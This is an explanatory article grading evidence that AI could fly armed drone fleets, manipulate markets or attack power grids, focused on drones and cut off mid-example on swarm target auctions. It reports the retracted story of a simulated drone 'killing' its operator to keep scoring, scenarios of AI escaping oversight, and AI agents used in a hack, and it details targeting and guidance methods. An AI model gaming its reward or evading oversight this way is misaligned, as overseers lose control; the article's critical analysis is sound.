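# Can AI run drone fleets, manipulate markets and break into power grids?

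## What the three claims say and how to grade the evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for software that does work once thought to require a mind, such as recognising a face or writing a program. Warnings about its more advanced forms often come down to three claims. The first is that AI could fly fleets of armed drones. The second is that it could manipulate financial markets, which means trading or spreading information to create a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. The third is that it could break into the computers that run electricity grids and cut off the power.

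Such claims date back to at least 2018, when the University of Cambridge, presenting a report on malicious uses of AI, wrote of commercial drones turned into "face-targeting missiles" and of attackers holding critical infrastructure to ransom. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were giving similar warnings, with short timelines. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that September that a more capable group of AI programs could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), two Associated Press reporters took this to include hacks into electrical grids and financial institutions, and added that some experts find the idea far-fetched. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named both the power grid and the financial markets as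 targets AI systems could attack, according to Vesti.bg's *Четири сценария, по които ИИ може да ни унищожи* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on his remarks to the New York Post.

### Two claims under each name

Each of the three claims has a weak form, in which a person uses AI to do the thing, and a strong form, in which an AI system does it for its own ends. For drones, the weak form is an army sending out aircraft that can find their own targets, and the strong form is software that takes command of aircraft and attacks people nobody told it to attack. For markets, the weak form is a trader using a program to flood an exchange with deceptive orders, and the strong form is a program that starts cheating the market for a purpose its owner never gave it. For power grids, the weak form is a government's hackers using AI tools to break in, and the strong form is an AI that attacks a grid because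 a blackout serves its own goals.

Most official warnings concern the weak form. A June 2026 report on AI misuse from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk focused on criminals, terrorist groups and hostile states, for whom AI would make attacks cheaper and faster (summarized in Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*). ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes the strong form, a scenario in which AI escapes human oversight and "commandeers vital infrastructure".

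People easily move from one to the other. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of AI programs to attack hospitals, and added that nobody knows what goals a model will eventually develop. Her first worry is about a goal that a person specified badly, while her second is about a goal that no person gave. Both may be reasonable, but evidence for the first doesn't support the second. A simple division into weak and strong is too coarse to show where a case like the hospital one belongs.

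### Four kinds of system

The word "AI" covers machinery that works in quite different ways, and some of what carries the label isn't AI in any useful sense.

Fixed-rule automation follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as opening a breaker when the current in a line exceeds a limit, or selling when the price falls below a threshold. Anyone who reads the rules can tell what the program will do in any given situation, although many such programs reacting to one another can still produce results that none of their programmers intended.

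Developers train an image recognition program by giving it a large number of labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. The finished program only takes in a new picture and produces a label, usually with a position in the frame and a degree of confidence. If a drone turns towards something the program has labelled "truck", an engineer has connected that label to the steering.

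In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. The designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, and training determines the behaviour. Training usually takes place in a simulator because it needs so many attempts. The reward rule is the weak point, because training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour the designer would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

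A language model produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take many steps in a row toward a goal. Someone types the goal, and the model writes the first step, such as a command to run. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next step. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. How far the agent can go without a person depends a good deal on the surrounding software, which may require approval for every step or for none.

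Real products mix these. A strike drone can hold itself level by fixed rules and use image recognition for the last few hundred metres, with no language model or reinforcement learning on board. So when a claim says "AI" did something, it helps to ask which component did it.

### The two scales

The evidence grade is a five-step scale for how good the evidence is that a system can do a task. An everyday example is the claim that a certain tent will stand up in a gale.

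| Evidence grade | What supports the claim | The tent |
|---|---|---|
| Argued | Someone gives reasons why it should work | The maker reasons from the strength of the poles |
| Simulated | It works in a computer model | The tent stays up in an engineer's model of the wind |
| Tested | It works in a staged trial | The tent stands in front of a large fan |
| Used | Someone reports it from the field | Campers say theirs survived a storm |
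| Confirmed | An independent party has checked the field report | A ranger found the tent standing, and the nearest weather station logged a gale |

The steps run from theoretical argument towards real-world use, which is not quite the same as from bad evidence to good. A carefully measured trial can teach more than a field report from an unknown source, and one success at any grade doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Each grade also applies only to a particular task under stated conditions. Finding a tank in an open field is a different task from finding it under a net in fog while someone jams the radio. If an attack needs five tasks in a row, and four are graded confirmed but the fifth has only been argued, the whole attack is graded as argued.

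The independence grade measures how much the system does without a person.

| Independence grade | What the system does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Assists | Informs or advises a person, who decides and acts | A parking sensor that beeps |
| Executes a given plan | Carries out steps that someone laid down | A washing machine running a cycle |
| Chooses the means to a given goal | Works out the steps itself | A driverless taxi that takes an address and picks the route |
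| Sets its own goal | Pursues something nobody asked for | No household machine does this; a cat that goes out at night is the nearest thing |

This is a rough convention. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a scale with more levels and notes that the field has no standard way of measuring autonomy. But its scale also separates executing a plan from acting independently, because the two call for different amounts of oversight.

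A high grade on one scale doesn't imply a high grade on the other. Breakers that open when the current is too high have worked in public view for generations, so their evidence grade is confirmed, but they are no more independent than the washing machine. An AI that decides for itself to seize a grid would be at the top of the independence scale, but describing such an AI is only an argument, so its evidence grade stays at the bottom.

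Researchers who study AI agents similarly distinguish what an agent can do from how much it does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a research assistant asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The request and the underlying model's capability stay the same across five levels of autonomy, while the user's role changes. On this view, autonomy is a design decision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly argues that an assessment of an agent's capability should inform, but not settle, how much autonomy an organisation allows it.

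*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and tests, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, so a figure quoted as a measure of independence may be a measure of skill. The review also reports that Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that higher levels of autonomy come within reach as systems grow more capable. They may well be right about the general trend, but a high test score still wouldn't show that a particular system acts alone.

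A reported attack on nine Mexican government agencies shows how the two grades work together. According to the security company Check Point, cited in The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, the attacker set tasks for two AI products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and left them to work out the steps. That is a field report, so the evidence grade on this account is "used". The independence grade is "choosing the means to a given goal". The case strongly supports the weak form of the hacking claim, but it doesn't support the strong form, because a person picked the victims.

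### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known story about an AI weapon turning on its own side comes from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a London conference on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) wrote up the talk for the host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In their account, a simulated drone was assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the human sometimes said no. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. After further training taught the system that killing the operator lost points, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

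The story spread on 1 June. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* logs its corrections. That evening the editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no actual person had died. Just before one in the morning they added the Air Force's denial. By half past seven they had a statement from the Society in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) that the service had run no such simulation. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) reports that people kept posting the original version anyway.

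The evidence grade was "simulated", and weakly so, before the correction, and is "argued" after it. In the original account, a man in a position to know described a computer simulation, but he named no system, and there was no paper or log to check. Defence and AI experts who spoke to a BBC reporter that week were very sceptical, and one thought "important context" was missing, according to TigPost's *US Air Force refuses report on AI drone attacking operator in test*.

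That downgrade should not depend on trusting the Air Force, which has an obvious interest in the matter. Channel 4's fact check, *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, acknowledges that outsiders cannot see every military simulation, but treats Hamilton's retraction and the denial together as strong evidence that this one never took place. The downgrade is justified even without that conclusion, because Hamilton was the story's only source and his retraction left nothing to support a higher grade.

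Even if every word of the story had been true, it would not have been evidence that a machine had set a goal of its own. A person gave the drone its goal, in the form of points for destroyed missile sites, and the drone itself found a horrible way to earn them. On the independence scale, that is the third grade, choosing the means to a given goal, which is also the grade of the driverless taxi. Vice compared the story with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paper clips, and the comparison is a good one, because there too a person supplies the goal. A system can do terrible things at the third grade, so the independence scale does not measure danger. Some people on social media suggested that any such test would more likely have followed a scenario planned in advance, in which case the grade would drop to executing a given plan.

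The claim now rests on an argument, which Hamilton stood by. He said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that "this is a plausible outcome". Suppose, for example, that 20 sites are left, each worth one point, and the operator forbids a quarter of the strikes. The drone can expect 15 points with the operator in place and 20 without. A 10-point penalty for killing the operator would cut that 20 to 10, but destroying the tower carries no penalty, so the drone could still score 20. A drone trained by reinforcement learning could learn to do this without any malice. It would only need enough attempts to hit the tower by chance and score better afterwards.

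But attacking the tower helps the drone's score only if the drone may strike without hearing from the operator. If it scores only after a human approves a strike, cutting the link stops it from earning points, and training would push it to protect the tower. A designer would also have to make the operator and the tower destructible in the simulator. The outcome is therefore plausible under one design but would lower the drone's score under the other, and Hamilton's account leaves unclear which he had in mind. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that aircraft have a further safeguard, a second, conventionally programmed computer that can cut off the first as soon as it does something strange. This might well keep a bad habit learned in training from causing harm in flight, though it would not stop the drone from learning it.

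### Errors to look for

The drone story spread as a real event when it described a simulation, and the same kind of error recurs across all three claims. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that recounts the whole sequence in the past tense. The word "simulation" appears only in a screenshot below the tweet's text. Readers can catch this error by finding the earliest account and checking what the speaker claims happened, and where.

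A vendor's claim can also be mistaken for a field result. A manufacturer's film of a drone hitting a target supports a grade of "tested" at most, however many units the company has sold, until someone reports a hit in the field. "Vendor" should include the companies that build AI models. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments help these companies recruit. That interest doesn't make a warning false, but a chief executive's forecast is still an argument and should be graded as one. Check Point sells security products, so its account of the Mexican attack deserves the same scrutiny.

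People also call ordinary automation "AI". Yampolskiy (2016), in *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, wrote that "intelligent trading software" had already caused market crashes, and took such failures as a warning about more general AI. They may be, but a program that sells whenever the price crosses a set level is fixed-rule automation. A crash it causes is evidence about bad rules and fast markets, and shows little about what a system that learns or plans would do.

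The last error is the opposite one, and sceptics are prone to it. They treat a lack of public evidence as a lack of capability. Armies classify their trials, trading firms guard their methods, and a grid operator may have good reasons not to disclose a break-in. Full Fact handled this properly in 2023, when it said that it could not verify what simulations the Air Force might have run and that there was no evidence for the one in the story. A lack of public evidence counts for more when the event would be hard to hide. If an AI system had blacked out a large city, investigators would have had a great deal to examine, so the lack of any such finding is evidence against the claim. A trading program that misleads other traders for a few seconds at a time could go unnoticed for years, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence either way.

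## Finding and striking a target with one drone

A fleet can do no more than the drones in it, so this section starts with a single drone. To strike without a pilot, it has to navigate, detect an object, identify it, choose it over other objects and steer into it. Afterwards, someone has to find out what it hit. Different software does each of these jobs, and the evidence that it works is much stronger for some jobs than for others.

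### Racing against human champions

Flying skill does not limit these machines. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift learned to fly by reinforcement learning, mostly in a simulator, and raced using its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. Racing has a solid grade of "tested" because rivals and spectators watched the races.

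But a race course makes the other tasks easy. Swift's designers knew where each gate stood and what it looked like, and they could rehearse the course in simulation as often as they wanted. Nobody hides the gates under nets, puts up fake ones or jams the radio. Every gate is a valid target, so the drone doesn't have to work out what to fly at, which is most of the problem on a battlefield.

### Finding the way without satellites

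Drones normally find their position by GPS, which both armies in Ukraine jam. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers, describes substitutes that run on the drone itself. One is visual odometry, in which software calculates how far the drone has moved by comparing each camera picture with the one before. Small errors build up, so on a long flight the drone also compares the ground below with stored satellite images and corrects its estimate when it finds a match.

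Ukraine's long-range strike drones use image matching to cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. They follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, which people plan around Russian air defences. One of these drones, the Lyutyi, is reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages, and operators still fly most of the final approach by hand. On the independence scale, this counts as executing a given plan.

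Both methods need visible features. Visual navigation on drones from the American manufacturer Skydio at first worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras picked out too few features from higher up. The company had to improve its software to reach 300 metres. Fog, snow cover or darkness can hide the features completely. Some Ukrainian drones have a cruise control for short jammed stretches that holds height, speed and direction, which is fixed-rule automation.

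The evidence grade for navigation is "used". In 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces flew a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI 95 km into contested territory, where it located a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. The grade isn't "confirmed" because accounts like this come from the armies and manufacturers themselves.

### Detecting and classifying objects

An image recognition program usually detects and classifies an object in one pass. It has to be quick because the drone is moving. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the Swedish company Scaleout's account of its own winter trial, gives a processing time of about 30 milliseconds for a drone flying at roughly 20 metres per second, so the drone travels about 60 centimetres before each result arrives.

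In Ukraine, the range at which drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions, according to CSIS. Developers there train small programs on narrow sets of pictures, partly because small programs fit on cheap chips and partly because they have proved more accurate than one large general-purpose program.

Weather is the most obvious cause of failure. Fog interfered with Scaleout's detection in Sweden, and CSIS lists rain, snow and night as problems for both ordinary and infrared cameras. The effect of decoys is harder to assess. CSIS says in its summary that the software counters decoys and camouflage, but in its chapter on target recognition it lists inflatable tanks and fake artillery among the things that confuse both software and people. The second claim is safer to rely on because the report gives no test results for the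 first. Each new trick also requires new training images, and the Ukrainian defence ministry's team now tests its programs on tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

Software can label a target correctly without establishing whether it is lawful to attack. Russia and Ukraine both field Soviet-designed tanks, so recognising a tank does not show which side it belongs to. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, has classes for infantry, civilian cars, minivans and trucks as well as armour. But a surrendering soldier still looks like infantry, although the laws of war forbid attacking him, and a minivan may carry a family or a mortar crew. Recognising types of vehicle is graded "used". Judging whether a person or vehicle is a lawful target is a separate task, and the claim that software could do it rests on argument.

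### Choosing among targets

When several objects are in view, Scaleout's software gives each a weighted score and passes the object with the highest score to the steering program. The company doesn't publish its formula, but suppose the software multiplies its confidence in each identification by a weight that mission planners set, such as 10 for a missile launcher and 2 for a truck. A possible launcher identified with 30 percent confidence would score 3, and a truck identified with 95 percent confidence would score 1.9, so the drone would go for the launcher. The planners may want this, but it also means that a decoy works best when it imitates something valuable, because even a poor imitation can outrank a real truck.

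People choose the weights and the software applies them, so this task is at the third independence grade, choosing the means to a given goal. The evidence grade is "tested", with some claims of battlefield use discussed below. CSIS, whose interviews run to about the end of 2024, found that onboard AI in Ukraine was still doing basic recognition and tracking and did not yet recommend which target to hit first.

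### Steering through the last stretch

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone through the last stretch to its target, even if the radio link is lost. It has the strongest evidence of any part of the chain. In a system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed to CSIS, the pilot finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch, and a red square closes around the truck. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. The module costs about $50 to $100.

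The main reason to hand control to the drone is jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks onto its target from 1 km away can continue towards it after losing its link to the pilot. Another reason is delay, since the pilot's signal can lag by two to three seconds, and a truck travelling at 64 km/h covers 36 to 53 metres in that time.

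CSIS reports that guidance of this kind raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though the ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The figures come from interviews with people in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not from a controlled comparison, and some of those companies sell drones or modules. The gain is smaller for very skilled pilots, who already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand. For them, the same figures imply an improvement of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times.

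A large improvement is still believable, because the mechanism is obvious and interviewees also said they needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A hit often means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius. The drone will probably reach the tank, but perhaps not the weak spot that would destroy it.

The software can also lose its target behind a building or in a sharp turn. Scaleout's drone keeps the last known position in memory, flies there and looks again. To get that position from a single camera, it uses the fact that things look smaller when they are further away:

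distance = (focal length of the camera in pixels × real width) ÷ width in the picture in pixels

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 metres wide that fills 10 pixels is 300 metres away. But the program has to assume the width from the label it gives the object. If it gives the same label to a car 2 metres wide that also fills 10 pixels, it will place the car at 300 metres when the true distance is 200. Scaleout says averaging over many frames brought its estimates to within 1 to 2 metres, but averaging would not help if the label were wrong in every frame.

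Terminal guidance is graded "used", based on many people's accounts. It was still a small part of the war in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

### Assessing the result

A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own camera, so a second drone usually has to check the damage. In Ukraine, people do most of this assessment. Several operators can watch the same video stream and log destroyed vehicles together, while AI helps decide which streams to watch. AI that assists a person in this way is graded "used", while software that judges damage on its own and decides whether to strike again is only "argued".

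This gap affects the earlier tasks too. A burning decoy can look much like a burning tank from above. If nobody notices that the drone hit a decoy, the strike counts as a success, and pictures from it may be used to train the next version.

### How a small error rate becomes many wrong targets

Suppose a drone searches an area containing 500 objects its software might react to. Five are real targets, and the other 495 are things such as wrecks, decoys, farm vehicles and ambulances. Suppose the software recognises 90 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects. These numbers are invented, but a 2 percent error rate would be a good selling point.

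On average the software flags 4.5 real targets (90 percent of 5) and 9.9 objects that aren't targets (2 percent of 495), so about 69 percent of what it flags is wrong. If ten drones each searched a stretch like this and attacked one flagged object at random, about seven would hit something that isn't a target.

Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.2 percent, would lower the wrong share to about 18 percent. Sending the original drone to a place where 50 of the 500 objects are real targets would lower it about as much, to 17 percent. So a person who draws a tight boundary around an enemy position can improve the result as much as years of work on the software. For the same reason, a drone with a fine record over trenches could do terribly over a town, where fewer of the objects it sees are real targets.

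Requiring two detections reduces errors less than it seems to, because a decoy that is convincing in one frame is usually convincing in the next. It would cut a 2 percent error rate to 0.04 percent only if the errors were independent.

Published error rates also need careful reading. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles. That rate is excellent if it means that 1.6 percent of alarms are false. If it instead means that 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set off an alarm, the network would produce many false alarms, because most sounds are harmless. For the strike drones, CSIS gives hit rates but no false-positive rate.

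### Weapons that may have chosen their own targets

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Five cases come up repeatedly in arguments over whether such weapons already exist.

| Case | What people set | What the software chose | Who vouches for it | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, since about 1990 | Area and types of radar | Which radar to attack | Its maker and the armies that bought it | Tested |
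| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unclear | Unclear | A UN panel, which the maker contradicted | Disputed; used at most |
| Test near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | A section of the front | Soldiers and a truck | A drone developer who was not there | Used, weakly |
| V2U, by 2025 | Unclear | Its target, reportedly | Ukrainian reports and CSIS | Used |
| ALMA, Sweden, January 2026 | Area and priorities | An armoured engineering vehicle | The companies involved | Tested |

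Weapons that select their own targets are an old idea and don't require modern AI. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to dive into. It detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library and attacks the source. Recognition is easy because a working radar transmits. The obvious defence is to switch the radar off.

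The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that drones and autonomous weapons, such as the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating forces in Libya the year before. News reports called this the first killing by an autonomous drone. The panel had said that such weapons could attack without a data link, but it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, or how anyone would know whether it was choosing its own target. The manufacturer said that an operator has to order the attack.

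A more specific claim appeared in June 2026. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that ten quadcopters had been used at the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator mode". They flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front and began to search, with no video and no link to an operator. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Drones with human pilots later checked the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

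The whole account rests on Kokhanovskyy, a drone supplier who was not present and was describing something he had heard about. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports him as saying that a military unit ran the trial near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and that it never led to wider use. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. The interview may be the most compelling evidence yet of such killings, as Tom's Hardware calls it, but the earlier evidence is weak. Nothing in these accounts shows how the later observers knew that these ten drones, rather than artillery or another drone, had killed the soldiers.

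There are still reasons to take him seriously. Each component existed by then, and it would be odd to invent, at an embassy event, conduct that his government officially forbids. The reported result was also modest, at about three targets for ten drones, and people who invent stories about their own products usually claim better results. CSIS, looking at the same period, concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", but its interviewers could easily have missed a single secret test. The event seems more likely than not to have happened in some form. Its evidence grade is "used", because no public evidence supports "confirmed".

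The main Russian case is the V2U strike drone. *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, says that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025 and that the drone identifies and selects targets independently. It also cites an April 2026 CSIS report as saying that the V2U can choose targets and coordinate with other drones. A captured drone is better evidence than a promotional film, which was nearly all that supported Russia's AI claims for its Lancet drone in 2023. But taking a drone apart mainly shows what it could do. Investigators would need its records from a particular attack to show that it chose the target itself. Ukraine, which captured the drone, also has an interest in how alarming it sounds.

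The Swedish trial is described in much more detail than any of the combat cases. It was part of ALMA, a programme for a cheap loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors that runs Scaleout's software on board. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, after someone pressed a button to start the system, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds and without communication. A pilot stood by to take over. People had set the mission's parameters, and the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. A staged field with a few vehicles is also an easy setting for a drone, for the reasons in the worked example. No order or combat use had followed by the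 time of the report.

None of the five supports the strong version of the drone claim. Where the human role is known, people chose the area and the kind of target, and launched the weapon.

### Where a person authorises the strike

In most Ukrainian strikes with terminal guidance, the pilot confirms the target and then hands over to the software. In a US live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, an operator likewise authorised the strikes, and software handled the navigation and final steering, according to the manufacturer in Defense and Munitions. With the Harpy, ALMA and the reported Ukrainian test, a person authorises a search of an area, but no one has to approve the specific target.

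The difference between these is smaller than it looks. A drone that locks on to a target 1 km away and flies at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to reach it. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot call the drone off when a bus pulls up beside the target. A person did decide to strike, but before the bus was there.

The US Department of Defense covers such weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. The revision strengthened the rules on testing and review. Small Wars Journal points out that the meaning of "appropriate" remains unclear, especially where jamming is heavy, and calls on the department to specify when humans may be out of the loop.

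Ukraine seems to ban fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage, as Tom's Hardware reports. Small Wars Journal says that the country prohibits AI during the final stage of interception, but that can't be quite right, because CSIS describes such software in serial production and at the front. Officials at the June event said that the government was discussing with companies whether to loosen the ban.

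### The UN talks and the case for binding rules

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps. On 5 September 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots said that states had "substantially diluted" it in the final hours, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The text was not yet public, but she told reporters that it defines autonomous weapons, addresses how the laws of war apply to them and reaffirms the need for human control, as Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports.

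A review conference in November then had to decide what to do with it. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The compromise gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

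The International Committee of the Red Cross wants fairly narrow binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and restrict the rest. Such rules might well allow the Harpy but would prohibit "Terminator mode". Supporters also worry about responsibility. If a drone without a communications link kills the wrong people, there may be no video or operator's log, so investigators could struggle to establish what happened, let alone whom to blame. Small Wars Journal also warns of escalation, in which each side automates because the other has, and people no longer have time to stop a crisis.

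Opponents reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that a ban would bind only those who obey it. The United States argued in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible conduct, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Military advantage is surely another motive, since a country whose drones keep losing their links to jamming has a strong reason to want drones that don't need a link.

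The hardest objection to a ban is that compliance would be difficult to check. A quadcopter that waits for a pilot's choice and one that chooses for itself may be the same aircraft in different software modes, so inspectors could not enforce a ban by counting hardware, as they can with missiles. They might look for a "person" class in the recognition program, but Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to stop the enemy copying it, and no army at war will hand over the key. A treaty could still be useful, because a ban can also work by making a weapon shameful to own. In 2021 campaigners were already suggesting that willing states go first and put pressure on the others, an approach that had largely worked with anti-personnel mines.

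## Coordinating a fleet of drones

Ten drones that can each find and strike a target may still all attack the same truck, unless someone or something assigns them different targets. Pilots, a computer on the ground or software on the drones can do this. News reports call all of these swarms, so a reader who sees a large number of drones in a headline still knows little about how much the software did.

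### Four things called swarms

| Arrangement | Who or what shares out the work | When one drone crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Light show | A designer, before take-off | The picture has a gap |
| Massed attack | The pilots, one for each drone | The other pilots carry on |
| One operator with several drones | The operator, while software does the flying | The operator sends another drone |
| Swarm | Software on the drones, within limits the operator set | The software gives its task to another drone |

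Each drone in a light show follows a pre-programmed path on a fixed schedule. Scenarios in which swarms of Chinese drones attack Taiwan sometimes draw on these shows, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. The shows are good evidence that a country can build many drones and keep them from colliding in calm weather.

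Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, often cited as an AI swarm, was probably a massed attack with one pilot per drone. On 1 June 2025, drones that Ukrainian agents had reportedly smuggled into Russia on trucks destroyed or damaged as many as 41 military aircraft, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. RUSI counts 117 drones, calls the attack "swarm-like" and notes its use of autopilot and machine-vision software. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said at the time that a corresponding number of operators took part. In these accounts, software helped each drone fly, but nothing suggests that the drones divided the targets among themselves. Getting the trucks close to the air bases was arguably the harder part, and the operation supposedly took a year and a half to plan.

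RUSI's commentary says that "single operator, multi-platform" best describes the current technology. One person picks the targets on a screen, and each drone finds its own way there.

From here on, "swarm" means a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves. Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, uses a stricter definition, in which every drone must know everything about all the others and be able to make decisions without a leader (Kryzhanivska, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, 2026). Few of the systems in the news meet his definition.

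### Positions and collisions

Each drone first needs the positions of the others. Usually, each one calculates its own position and broadcasts it by radio. In a mesh network, each drone also relays its neighbours' messages, so two drones that are out of range of each other can communicate through a third.

These positions are always slightly wrong and slightly old. If each drone can misjudge its position by 10 metres, two drones that appear to be 15 metres apart may be about to collide. If two drones are flying towards each other at 20 metres per second each, positions that are one second old overstate the gap between them by 40 metres.

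The simplest way to prevent collisions is to give every drone its own height, which is fixed-rule automation. With gaps of 5 metres, 25 drones take up 120 metres of vertical space. A more flexible method copies birds. As The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* explains, a flock of starlings has no central brain, and its movement comes from a few simple rules that every bird follows. A drone might steer away from any neighbour that is too close and otherwise keep up with the group. It only needs to know about the drones around it, so the method works about as well for 1,000 drones as for ten. Dividing up targets is harder, because the best choice for one drone can depend on another at the far side of the group.

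### Dividing targets by auction

If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random, they attack only about 6.5 of the targets on average, because each target has a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of not being picked. Real drones would probably do worse, since drones running identical software tend to pick the same conspicuous target.

Ranking targets by priority solves part of the problem. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, can be fired in salvoes in which the first missile takes the highest-priority target and the second takes the next. But a ranking doesn't account for which weapon is closest to which target. An auction does, using a method that the mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas devised in 1979 for matching any list of workers to jobs. In this invented example, the numbers are flying times in seconds.

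| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Drone B | 15 | 50 | 55 |
| Drone C | 40 | 45 | 30 |

If the shortest flights are assigned first, A goes to target 1 (10 seconds) and C goes to target 3 (30 seconds). That leaves B with target 2 (50 seconds), for a total of 90 seconds.

In the auction, every target starts with a price of zero seconds. Each drone's software adds each target's price to the flying time to reach it and bids for the target with the lowest total. It then raises that target's price by the gap between its lowest and second-lowest totals, plus one second to keep the bidding from stalling. The higher price makes a contested target less attractive to the other drones.

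1. A compares 10, 20 and 60. It takes target 1 and raises the price to 11.
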